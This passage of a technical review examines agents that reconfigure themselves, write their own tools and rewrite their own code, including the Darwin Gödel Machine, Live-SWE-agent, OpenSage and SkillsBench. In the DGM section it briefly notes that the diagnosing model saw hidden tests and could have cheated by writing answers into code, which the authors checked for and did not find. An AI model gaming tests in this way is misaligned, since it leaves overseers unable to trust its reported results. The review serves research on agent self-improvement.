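During a stage, the agent can use only the tools in its current toolbox, plus one tool for changing the configuration and another for ending the task. When the configuration no longer suits the task, the agent calls the reconfiguration tool with a summary of its progress and the changes it wants. The tool returns the full list of available tools, the record of earlier stages and instructions for writing a new configuration. The agent writes one and begins the next stage with an empty history, relying on the knowledge it carried over.

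Without special training, ToolSelf did about as well as agents specialised for particular kinds of task. Zhou and colleagues then trained it on successful runs and rewarded or penalised its reconfigurations according to whether the whole task succeeded. After this training, it scored on average 28.8 points higher than the baseline with a fixed configuration. These results suggest that an agent's configuration can make a large difference to its performance.

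The toolbox is always a subset of a fixed pool, though. If the pool were the archive's four parsers, the agent would have 16 possible toolboxes, counting the empty one, and could not read the binary file with any of them. If the pool included a tool for running code, the agent could write a parser, but reconfiguration as Zhou and colleagues define it has no step for adding that parser to the pool.

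The sub-goal and the strategy are harder to classify, because the agent writes them as free text. It could write a strategy that nobody had listed, such as treating each reading in the binary file as a difference from the last. That strategy might help a great deal, but the text doesn't take in a file and return records, and the next reconfiguration may replace it. There would be a stronger case for calling a set of instructions a component if the agent saved it under a name and reused it for a certain kind of job.

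*EvolveMem* (2026) presents another borderline case, a memory system that tunes how it retrieves stored information. A language model reads logs of failed answers, identifies likely causes and proposes changes to settings such as search weights and answer style. The system tests each change before accepting it. This is a search through a fixed menu, except that the model can also propose parameters outside the original set. A parameter has no effect unless some code reads it. If the existing code could already act on the new parameter, the system was still choosing among existing options, including one its designers had not listed. If the system also wrote the code that acts on the parameter, it may have built a new part.

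### Ten thousand experiments on dashcam video

Xiaoyi Li makes a more ambitious claim for a menu search in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (March 2026). Li reports 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, which two language-model agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out over 27 days. Li wanted to know whether the agents were searching for architectures or merely tuning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), and concluded that they had achieved "genuine architecture discovery".

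Li also builds Orze, the software that coordinated the experiments. Orze lists the paper as its citation and includes autonomous research agents only in its commercial version. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

Each design in the study has a backbone, a large pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers. An encoder combines those numbers across time, and a pooling method reduces them to one summary for the final prediction. The 6 backbones, 5 encoders and 4 pooling methods make 120 possible architectures. Each can be paired with 900 combinations of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and other training options, for a menu of 108,000 entries. In each round, an agent received the leaderboard and recent failures, then returned three to five ideas as structured forms with separate fields for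 the backbone, the encoder and the other choices.

The agents seem to have searched this menu well. After 50 experiments, their best average precision was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. A score of 1 means the model ranked every collision video above every harmless one. The random baseline had only 172 experiments in all, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Both searches used the same kinds of parts, so the comparison measures skill at choosing among them.

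These scores look inconsistent with the 0.9245 that Li gives as the headline result. According to the appendices, Li scored experiments on a validation set of 177 videos to guide the search, and reported results for the top designs on a separate test set of 139 videos. The convergence figures are therefore probably validation scores, and 0.9245 a test score. Keeping the best of many attempts on the same 177 videos tends to inflate the winning score, so the test score is the better guide to performance on new footage.

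#### What the 94% measures

Li's main evidence for architecture discovery is an analysis of variance. Li sorted 838 experiments into 12 groups by backbone and encoder. Differences between the groups accounted for 94% of the variation in scores, and the other 6% came from training settings within the groups.

This shows which choices mattered, but not who made the options. Suppose the archivist tries the four supplied parsers on an XML file, with six settings each. The XML parser recovers between 90% and 100% of the records, depending on the setting, and the others recover none. The choice of parser explains more than 99% of the variance in those 24 runs, even though the runs produced no new parser.

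The percentage also depends heavily on which experiments go into the calculation.

| Experiments analysed | Number | Variance attributed to architecture |
|---|---|---|
| After the bug fixes | 838 | 94% |
| After the bug fixes, 10 from each group | 110 | 50% |
| Full campaign | 1,299 | 79% |
| Second collision dataset | 31 | 75% |

The 31 experiments in the last row came from the random baseline procedure, so no agent chose their designs. Li nevertheless cites the row as confirmation that the agents discovered architectures, because a different backbone won on the second dataset.

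Orze's *Self-Evolving Search Spaces*, a later package that supports a paper under review, gives lower figures. It attributes 51% of the variance to architecture on the original dashcam dataset and about 15% on UCF-101, a collection of videos of human actions. In a further test that also adjusted the backbone, architecture accounted for 12% and the learning rate for 79%. How much the learning rate matters has no bearing on whether an agent searching such a menu builds new parts.

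Li has better evidence for the narrower claim that the agents did more than tune settings. Earlier work had found that leading models mostly tune hyperparameters when they run machine-learning experiments. In Li's study, four of the five best results came from ideas that the agents proposed directly and that involved choosing an architecture. The fifth came from an automatic sweep of settings. However, choosing an architecture from a list is still configuration.

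#### Who made the winning parts

The winning design combined V-JEPA 2, a pretrained video model, with an encoder called Zipformer. Li says no human had proposed this configuration, which may be true of the exact pair, but *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) had already applied V-JEPA 2 to collision prediction. That paper came from Nexar, the company that supplied the dashcam dataset, and was published in October 2025, before Li's agents first proposed V-JEPA 2 on 17 February 2026. Among the experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance, so most of the benefit came from V-JEPA 2, which people had already tried on this data.

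The agents did not design the encoders either, but selected one by entering its name in a form. Li's appendices give the formulas for four encoder families. One, Zipformer, comes from speech-recognition research published in 2023. Two others are based on RetNet and Mamba, which are also published designs, and the fourth alternates layers of those two kinds.

Li acknowledges that the agents could write specifications in that form but could not check how the code carried them out. Because of a bug, the program ignored the requested pooling method for much of the campaign and always took an average, so the 120 named architectures amounted to at most 30 different ones. Three bugs together misconfigured about 8,975 experiments before people found and fixed them. The best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245 in jumps that coincided with the fixes, although the 0.8478 came from a contaminated test set.

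The agents did have some influence on code. When an experiment crashed, a language model could diagnose the error and propose a patch, and 52 of 64 such attempts worked the first time. The patches kept existing parts working, for example by reducing the batch size when memory ran out, but didn't add new ones.

The agents proposed one option that Li notes was not in the initial design space. They suggested running three backbones together and joining their outputs, of 1,024, 768 and 768 numbers, into a single array of 2,560. If an agent also wrote the code that joins the arrays, the combined extractor is arguably a constructed component, though a small one, since joining arrays takes about a line of code. The agents generated more than 50 variants of the extractor, and the best ranked tenth.

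## How agents write tools for themselves

An agent that can run code can also save it, so it can add to its own tools while it works, as the archive's agent did with its binary parser. Making and reusing a tool involves six steps: noticing that no existing tool fits, writing one, testing it, describing it, storing it and retrieving it later. Tool-making systems differ mainly in how they handle these steps, and some skip one or two.

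### From a missing tool to a stored one

The agent first has to notice that it lacks a tool. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving from Tool User to Creator via Training-Free Experience Reuse*, describe a system, UCT, that makes this an explicit step. When the agent requests a tool, the program searches both the supplied tools and the ones the agent made earlier. If the search fails, the agent opens a build ticket that states the sub-problem and summarizes the context. Other developers remind the agent after every action that it may write a tool. With either method, a model may keep using clumsy commands when it needs a tool, or write a tool it doesn't need. In tests for *SkillCraft* (2026), a benchmark of tool reuse, weaker models tended to combine tools even when the task didn't require it.

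Next, the agent writes the code and has to decide how general to make it. A parser with one file's header length built in is quick to write, but it won't work on the instrument's other files unless the agent takes the extra time to make it read the length from the header. Shen and colleagues criticize earlier systems for mostly making narrow tools. UCT writes its tools in a separate loop so that drafts and error messages don't fill up the conversation about the original problem.

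UCT's model writes a test script along with each tool's code, and the program runs both in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. A second model then reviews the code and the results, and the first model revises the tool until it passes both the test and the review. The review is useful because a model that misreads a file format is likely to repeat the mistake in its own test. The archive's check is more independent, since the expected number of records comes from the file, but it would still not detect a reading in the wrong unit.

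The description matters because it is often all the agent sees when it later looks for a tool. UCT packages the code with instructions for calling it, a list of the software it needs and its test results. If the archive's agent had labelled its parser "data script", it might have written another parser when the second file arrived.

A script becomes a retained tool when the agent stores it. An agent can run a few lines of code once and discard them, save them to a file that lasts until the end of the task, or register them as a tool for later tasks. A crowded library is harder to search, so between tasks UCT merges similar tools, deletes duplicates and drops tools that often fail or that the agent rarely uses.

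When the library is small, the system can show the agent every tool at once. With a larger library, the agent has to search or browse, and it may overlook the right tool or load a useless one. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents had trouble judging which stored skills were worth loading, and that what they did load was often noisy or lacked the detail the agents needed.

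Shen and colleagues report gains of 20.86% and 23.04% on maths and science benchmarks. They also built a test set of 959 questions for this kind of work and left out any that a model could answer from its own knowledge. An agent would probably gain less from tool-making on an ordinary mix of questions.

### Voyager, LATM and CREATOR

Three systems from 2023 established most of this procedure. Voyager played Minecraft by writing small programs for jobs such as mining or crafting. It saved the programs that worked to a library, looked them up by description and could call them from new programs. To save money, LATM ("large language models as tool makers") had an expensive model write a function from a few examples and a cheaper one use it on further problems of the same kind. CREATOR had a model write a general tool for a problem before working out how to apply it to the particular case.

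The systems differed in whether they kept the tools they made. Shen and colleagues describe CREATOR's tools as short-lived because it did not retain them, whereas Voyager saved its code and built up a collection. But Voyager worked in a game, where an agent repeatedly meets the same few kinds of task. It was less clear that saving code would help an agent whose problems vary more.

### Live-SWE-agent

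Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, tested tool-making on bug reports from real software projects. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that lets a language model run commands in a Linux shell and read the output, and changed only the text that the model receives. They explain in the opening prompt how to write a tool as a Python script and note that the tool need not be general. After each command, the model is also prompted to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

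The prompt also tells the agent to make at least a simple editing tool, so the agent doesn't have to notice that need for itself. Such a tool is useful because the standard command `sed` reports success even when it can't find the text to replace, and the agent may then carry on as if it had fixed the bug. An editing tool that the agent wrote prints a warning when the text is missing.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports and other software tasks.

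| Model | Shell only | With tool-making | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 |

All four models did better, at little or no extra cost. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and fell by a cent with GPT-5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, the tool-making agent solved 45.8%, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which used the same model with human-written tools for viewing and editing. So on these tasks, the tools an agent made for itself were at least about as useful as human-written ones.

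Xia and colleagues also ran three versions of the agent on 50 of the problems to find out where the benefit came from. The shell-only version solved 62%. With the tool-making prompt but no reminders, the agent made 2.92 tools per problem but solved only one more problem, or 64%. With the reminders as well, it made 3.28 tools per problem and solved another six, or 76%.

Xia and colleagues think the reminders led to tools better suited to each problem. That may be right, but they did not test reminders without tool-making, and stopping to reflect might also help an agent that makes no tools. The sample is also small, and the total gain fell from 14 points on these 50 problems to 4.8 on all 500.

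The same procedure can make weaker models perform worse. GPT-5-Nano's solve rate on the 50 problems fell from 44% to 14%, because it didn't grasp what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. It failed at making tools, whereas the stronger models could already write tools that ran, so their solve rates measure whether an agent benefits from its tools.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools at the end of each task, so it does not yet meet Ren and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, although Xia and colleagues call it "self-evolving". They suggest saving useful tools for later tasks as a next step.

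### What a tool listing shows

Xia and colleagues published parts of several tools, including one that resembles the archive's parser. The agent was working on Open Library, a book-cataloguing project whose code has to read library records in a format called MARC. The binary version of MARC is hard to read with shell commands, so the agent wrote a script called `marc_analyzer.py` that prints a record in readable form.

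The script reads the file at a given path and decodes its contents with `MarcBinary`, which it imports from Open Library's own code. It then calls `read_edition`, also from Open Library, to extract the edition's details, and prints them. If the record has no language field, the script prints "NOT FOUND" for that field.

The script works as one part because the agent can run it with a single shell command. The agent can also use it on any number of MARC files during the task. But the decoder was already in the project folder when the agent began. The agent mostly joined two existing functions and added some lines to display the result, much as the archive's agent chained its ZIP and XML parsers. The script is therefore a wrapper, code that gives existing code a more convenient interface. It barely meets the criterion's second condition, that no combination of supplied parts yields the component.

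Another of the published tools, `go_analyzer.py`, has more logic of its own. It searches files written in the programming language Go for definitions, imports and every use of a given name. To find a record type, for example, it looks for `type`, the record's name, `struct` and an opening brace. The agent wrote these patterns itself instead of calling an existing Go parser. They are cruder than a parser and can mistake a comment for a definition. Still, the agent used the tool while solving a problem that the best earlier system had not solved.

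A quick way to tell a wrapper from new logic is to imagine the script without the functions it imports from other people's projects. Without Open Library's decoder, the MARC script couldn't read any records. The Go script would lose little, because most of its Go-specific logic is in its own patterns. A wrapper can still be useful, but a developer who presents one as a new parser is taking credit for someone else's work.

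### OpenSage

*OpenSage* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a kit for building agents, goes further by letting the model write its own tools and set up sub-agents to handle parts of a task. It supplies "meta-tools", which are tools for making other tools. The agent writes a Python or Bash program together with a description, an interface and a list of the software it needs. OpenSage checks this accompanying information and registers the tool. As Li and colleagues describe it, the check doesn't cover whether the tool does its job.

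OpenSage arranges tools in folders, each with a summary of its contents. The agent sees only the top level at first and opens the folders it needs, so a large library doesn't fill its prompt. Each set of tools runs in its own container, an isolated environment with its own software, so tools that need conflicting versions of a program can coexist.

In OpenSage, the model creates a sub-agent by writing a configuration that names a foundation model and some tools and gives instructions, a description and a starting memory. OpenSage saves the sub-agent in a pool, where the main agent can find it by name and reuse it. In one task, the agent had to produce a file that would crash libarchive, a program for unpacking archives. Its first file failed, so the agent created a sub-agent called `gdb_helper`, gave it debugging tools and asked it to trace what the program did with the file. The sub-agent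 reported where the program had left the expected path. The agent then found that it had forgotten to set a flag in the file, and the corrected file caused the crash.

`gdb_helper` is a borderline case of construction. People supplied its model and debugging tools, so choosing them was configuration. But its instructions were new text, and unlike the strategies ToolSelf's agent writes, they belong to a named helper that the main agent can call repeatedly.

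#### Results with and without the new functions

On the full CyberGym benchmark, which tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 real software vulnerabilities, an OpenSage agent running GPT-5 solved 60.2%. OpenHands, another agent kit, solved 39.4% with the same model on a higher reasoning setting. The comparison doesn't show how much tool-writing contributed, because the OpenSage agent also had professional tools for debugging, code analysis and fuzzing (running a program on many varied inputs to make it fail).

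Li and colleagues then removed functions one at a time on 300 of the CyberGym tasks.

| Function removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Running several sub-agents on the same task and merging their answers | The solve rate fell. On the 27 tasks where the full system had used this function, it solved 15% more. |
| Creating sub-agents during the task | The solve rate fell substantially. The agent had to condense its history 13.1 times per task instead of 6.4, and lost details each time. |
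| The whole tooling system, leaving a plain terminal | The solve rate fell substantially. |
| All of these functions | The solve rate fell below that of the version without the tooling system. |

The results support letting the model create sub-agents, since the rise in condensed histories suggests a plausible reason for the drop. They are much weaker evidence about writing tools. The version with a plain terminal lost the supplied debuggers and fuzzers as well as the ability to make new tools, so either loss could explain its lower score. Li and colleagues say the two are hard to separate because the agent builds new tools on top of the supplied ones. A version that kept the supplied tools and only blocked new ones would have been more informative.

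The full system wrote 39 tools over the 300 tasks, including fuzzers that follow the rules of an input format and generators for particular file types. The agent wrote a tool in at most 39 tasks, or 13%. Live-SWE-agent made more than three tools per problem, but it was prompted to make at least one. The 39 tools are good evidence that a model can make specialised tools when it gets the chance, but they reveal little about how much those tools help.

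Li and colleagues stopped OpenSage from creating sub-agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 varied computing tasks, because many of the tasks were too simple to need them. OpenSage solved 78.4% (±2.2 points) and a rival agent called Droid solved 77.3% (±2.2 points) with the same model, so neither was clearly better.

Models also misused these functions. GPT-5 tried to run a tool called `applypatch` that did not exist, and called a sub-agent before creating it. It also gave a debugger and a fuzzer to another sub-agent that was meant only to read code. It recovered from the first two mistakes, and the third did no visible harm, but Li and colleagues conclude that current models don't use such functions consistently.

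### How often agents reuse their tools

A tool library is meant to let work on one problem save work on the next. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether this happened in two mathematics systems with reported accuracy gains.

The first, LEGO-Prover, writes formal proofs that the program Isabelle can verify. It makes up to 100 attempts at each problem and had stored more than 20,000 lemmas, small proven results that later proofs could use. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues examined the published logs of the final attempts on solved problems. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6%, had appeared in the model's prompts at that stage. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. When they matched lemmas by name alone, to allow for rewording, they found only six that the system had reused, each once.

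A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. To test this, they ran a version in which each problem had its own library, so nothing could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, with 50 attempts each and two runs, this version solved only one problem fewer than the original. They suspect that LEGO-Prover gained mainly from breaking problems into steps and retrying the steps that failed.

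The second system, TroVE, writes Python programs to answer maths questions. It generates 15 programs for each question and takes the most common answer. It writes five without using its function library, five to try adding a function to the library, and five to try using a function already there. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE again on 3,201 test questions. At the end, its libraries held 15 functions, leaving aside simple import statements. Only two of these were reused in correct solutions. A test for perfect squares was reused once, and a test for prime numbers was reused twice.

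They then stopped TroVE from using its library but still let it generate 15 programs per question. The version without reuse was more accurate on three of the four subjects they tested, significantly so in two. In number theory, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. The original did slightly better in geometry. Most of TroVE's benefit seems to have come from voting among many attempts, which needs no library.

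These findings concern whether the systems benefit from the tools they make. Both systems could make tools, and Isabelle had verified LEGO-Prover's lemmas. But under DreamCoder's compression rule, a function that the system never calls again can't save as much code as it adds, even if it is correct.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out most of the study's limits. They looked at only two systems and two datasets, and they suspect that the maths questions were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common. LEGO-Prover also had less chance to learn from 12 problems than from a full set. The models were weak by current standards. TroVE ran on CodeLlama with 7 billion parameters, and the new LEGO-Prover runs used GPT-4o-mini. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) examined LEGO-Prover in more depth in a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*,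 and remained sceptical. They asked that future comparisons give the version without a library the same computing budget.

Later results with stronger models are more favourable. *SkillCraft* tested agents that could save combinations of tool calls and reuse them. Models that solved more tasks also tended to cut more steps through reuse, with a correlation of 0.53. Success had a correlation of 0.65 with how reliably the saved combinations ran, which is a measure of making tools rather than reusing them. The link between reuse and ability is moderate, and many of the saved combinations would count as arrangements of supplied tools. Even so, it suggests that the near absence of reuse in 2024 was partly due to the models and the tasks.

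### Skills by people and skills by models

More recently, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of current models with that of people. It studies skills, which are folders that hold a file of instructions and sometimes scripts or reference material. A skill is more loosely defined than a tool. About 60% of the public skills that Li and colleagues could download contained only the instruction file, which can guide an agent but can't take an input and return an output.

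SkillsBench has 87 tasks from fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity, and a fixed program checks each answer. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and agent program three times on every task, with and without human-written skills. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved.

Three of the combinations also had a third condition. One session of the agent was shown the task and told to write skills for it but not to solve it. A new session then tried the task with only those skills.

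| Agent and model | No skills | Skills the model wrote | Skills people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The models scored lower with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills. For any combination, at most 8 of the 261 runs with self-written skills were missing, and the scores would still have been lower if all the missing runs had succeeded. The Claude runs used a higher effort setting when the model wrote its own skills, which should have raised those scores if anything.

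Li and colleagues chose a small number of runs with extreme results and read through them to find out why. With Codex and Gemini, the second session never opened or mentioned the new skills in 10 of the 12 runs they examined. These runs show a failure of retrieval and can't be used to judge how well the skills were written. With Claude Code, both sessions shared one run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time for the task. In one case, the first session had already produced a correct answer but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

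Some skills were bad. For a task that used radar to measure vital signs, the model wrote a script whose plausibility check was too loose to catch an implausible result. In another task, a skill specified millimetres as the unit of a 3D scan, and the agent gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The second example is weaker evidence of a bad skill, because the maintainers later changed the checking program to accept the millimetre reading as well.

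Even the clearest success for a self-written skill was limited, because the skill was an answer key for one task and would be useless on another. In the first session, the agent had examined the app it was supposed to repair and listed the faulty parts and every item the checking program would look for. With this list, the agent passed in the second session, while the agent with the human-written skill failed.

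The measured gain from human-written skills is probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and picked skills from the top quarter for quality. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* argues that many of the skills were tailored to their tasks, and found that pass rates dropped when agents had to search a large collection for skills. On tailoring, Li and colleagues report that contributors had to write skills independently of the tasks and that reviewers rejected any that gave away solutions. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark proposal, argues more broadly that nearly all evidence for skills comes from tests in which someone picked the right skill for the task. These criticisms don't explain why the models' own skills did harm, but they do mean that the gap between the last two columns partly reflects careful selection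 by people.

SkillsBench appears to contradict Live-SWE-agent, whose models gained from the tools they wrote. SkillsBench used newer models, so model strength can't explain the difference, but timing may. Xia and colleagues argue that an agent can't tell at the start which tools it will need, and that in the MARC case the need only became clear during the work. Live-SWE-agent wrote each tool while working on a problem and used it immediately, so it had no trouble finding it. In SkillsBench, the agent had to guess in one session what would help, then discover what it had written in another session, without access to the earlier reasoning. Neither study tried both arrangements on the same tasks, so this explanation is likely but untested.

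## How agents rewrite their own program

Some agents write new tools without changing their existing program. Other systems edit the program itself, including the prompts, the supplied tools and the loop that connects them to the model. The strictest design for such a system dates from 2003 and remains theoretical.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary, possibly poor problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms, which are formal statements it takes as given. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's starting code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores expected future success minus a penalty for the computation used.

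The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites and attempted proofs that running a particular rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds a valid proof, the machine runs that rewrite, which may replace the problem solver, the proof searcher or both.

This condition is stricter than it sounds because the value of waiting includes any better rewrite the unchanged program might find if it kept searching. Schmidhuber concludes that any change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, resources and initial search method, so a small improvement can't block a larger one.

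A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even unlimited computing time would not remove this limit. With limited time, the machine also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt a change without proof because it worked in trials.

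Practical agents lack some of the axioms they would need to prove that a change to their program is worth keeping. To prove this of its binary parser, the archive's agent would need axioms about which files will arrive and how its foundation model will behave with a fifth tool on the list. Nobody has useful axioms about the model's behavior. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A tool for running tests may confuse a coding agent if it was designed for a different setup, even though such a tool seems bound to help.

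They therefore replaced the proof with an experiment: the system makes the change, runs the new version on a benchmark and checks the score. Testing self-modifications is an older idea than the Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues describe Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which undid changes to a system's behaviour when they failed to speed up its long-term reward. A test is much weaker evidence than a proof, because it covers only the tasks it includes and doesn't show whether a better change was available.

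### Agents written as code

Meta Agent Search, which Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024, was a step towards a practical self-rewriting agent. A language model called the meta agent writes each new agent as code, instead of arranging supplied blocks such as a drafting step and a checking step. An evaluator scores the agent on a benchmark, and the meta agent uses the score when it writes the next one.

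However, the meta agent itself never changes, and none of the agents it writes takes over its job.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025, uses the same agent to solve programming tasks and to edit the Python files that make up the agent's scaffold. Zhang and colleagues reason that editing its own program is also a programming task, so an agent that improves on a coding benchmark should also get better at improving itself.

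The first agent was deliberately simple. It had a foundation model, a tool for running shell commands, and an editing tool that could only show or overwrite whole files. The DGM then ran for 80 rounds, with one new agent per round.

Each round begins with the archive, which holds every earlier agent that can still edit code. The DGM picks a parent from it at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its weight is

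1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

An archive of three agents might look like this.

| Share of tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent is not the most likely to be chosen here, because the DGM has already tried four changes to it. Even the weakest agent can still be chosen, because a later change might turn it into a strong one.

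Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure using the parent's source code, the log of a task the parent failed, the task's hidden tests and the test results. o1 is given a fixed prompt to propose one improvement that would help on any software project, written as a feature request. The parent then works on this request as it would on any other programming task, but on its own code, and the result is the child.

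Because o1 is given the hidden tests, it could cheat by requesting code that contains the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this.

The DGM then tests the child in stages to save money. The child first tries 10 tasks, which is enough to tell whether it can still edit code. If it can't, the DGM discards it. On SWE-bench Verified, a child that passes tries 50 more tasks, and it goes on to a set of 200 only if it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing all 80 agents that way would have cost about $28,000. The whole run, including the edits and the larger tests, cost about $22,000 and took two weeks.

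A child agent can enter the archive without outscoring its parent. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have rejected both, ending the lineage that led to the best agent.

### Scores and controls

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM separately on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed to see which parts mattered.

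| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent from the full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, edits only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests the effect of self-modification by having the starting agent make every change, so improved agents never do the editing. This version gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 in the full run. More than half of the improvement therefore came from repeated rewriting and testing, which a fixed editor can do, and the rest depended on letting improved agents edit. The improved agents also seemed to be better editors, since about 51% of the agents in the full run could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every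 change.

Removing the archive hurt performance the most. Without it, the system can't go back to an earlier agent when an edit makes the latest one worse. On Polyglot, this version finished with the same score it started with. The version in the fourth row resembles SICA, another self-editing coding agent from 2025, and also finished well behind the full DGM.

The SWE-bench comparison is uneven because the full DGM run cost about twice as much as the version with a fixed editor or the one without an archive, each of which cost about $10,000. The full DGM's SWE-bench result also comes from a single run. On Polyglot, three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lead of around 10 points is unlikely to be luck, though the reduced versions may vary more.

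As in the dashcam study, the winning score is probably too high. The Polyglot scores in the table come from a small subset of exercises. On the full benchmark, the starting agent scored 14.2%, almost the same as on the subset, but the best agent's score fell from 38.0% to 30.7%. The full benchmark's gain of 16.5 points is a better estimate than the subset's 24.

On SWE-bench, people had built agents about as strong as the DGM's best agent. OpenHands, a leading open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. On Polyglot, the DGM's best agent clearly beat Aider, which people had developed for about a year while testing it on that benchmark.

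#### Other models, benchmarks and languages

If the changes suited only one model or one benchmark, they would not help with others. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the best agents with other foundation models and on other benchmarks.

| Best agent from | Tested on | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench run (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
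| SWE-bench run | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench run | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot run (o3-mini) | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot run | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot run | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The SWE-bench agent transferred well. Zhang and colleagues say the Polyglot agent did too, but gains of just over one point with the two Claude models are weak evidence. The main change in that agent was that it ran the tests and used the results to try again. This may have helped o3-mini do something the Claude models already did unprompted.

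Transfer between programming languages worked better. An agent from a run that used only Python exercises did about as well in the other languages as an agent from a run that used all the languages, so its improvements weren't specific to Python.

### What SWE-bench's faults change

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had found in an audit that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The company also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions.

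That comes to at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. If the DGM's 200 tasks are similar, the faults lowered the scores of both the first agent and the last, but scores well above 50% were still possible. The faults can't by themselves explain a rise of 30 points.

Contamination is harder to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues thought it likely that models' training data included SWE-bench. The model's weights didn't change during the run, so it can't have memorized more solutions. But a better scaffold might help it use what it had already memorized, for example by giving it three attempts and keeping the one that did best in tests. The 50.0% is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent would handle unfamiliar software, and some of the gain may come from recall.

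The comparison between the first and last agents is more reliable than either score alone, and the results on Polyglot support it. Models are less likely to have trained on Polyglot, and the agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the starting agent's score on it without having seen any of its tasks. The same reasoning applies to the tests of Live-SWE-agent, which compared each model with itself on SWE-bench Verified. The DGM's code edits are on record, so the reliability of the scores doesn't affect whether it constructed anything.

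### What the DGM added to itself

Zhang and colleagues published the edits that led to the best agents, so readers can compare each new feature with the program the DGM started with. The first six rows below come from the SWE-bench run. The last comes from the Polyglot run, which also produced its own versions of several of the first six features.

| Feature | What the starting program had | Judgement |
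|---|---|---|
| Rejects patches that are empty or change only test files, then retries | No such check | New function, simple idea |
| Shows chosen lines of a file | Instructions for doing this in the shell | A convenience, already common |
| Replaces one exact passage of text | Whole-file overwriting | New function here, already common |
| Summarises a conversation that has grown too long | Code that recognised the error and did nothing | New function here, already common |
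| Writes up to three solutions, tests them and picks the best | Functions for running tests, scoring reports and choosing between solutions | Mostly an arrangement of supplied parts |
| Shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results | No such step | New control flow, already common |
| Inserts text at a given line and undoes edits | Whole-file overwriting | New functions here, standard in text editors |

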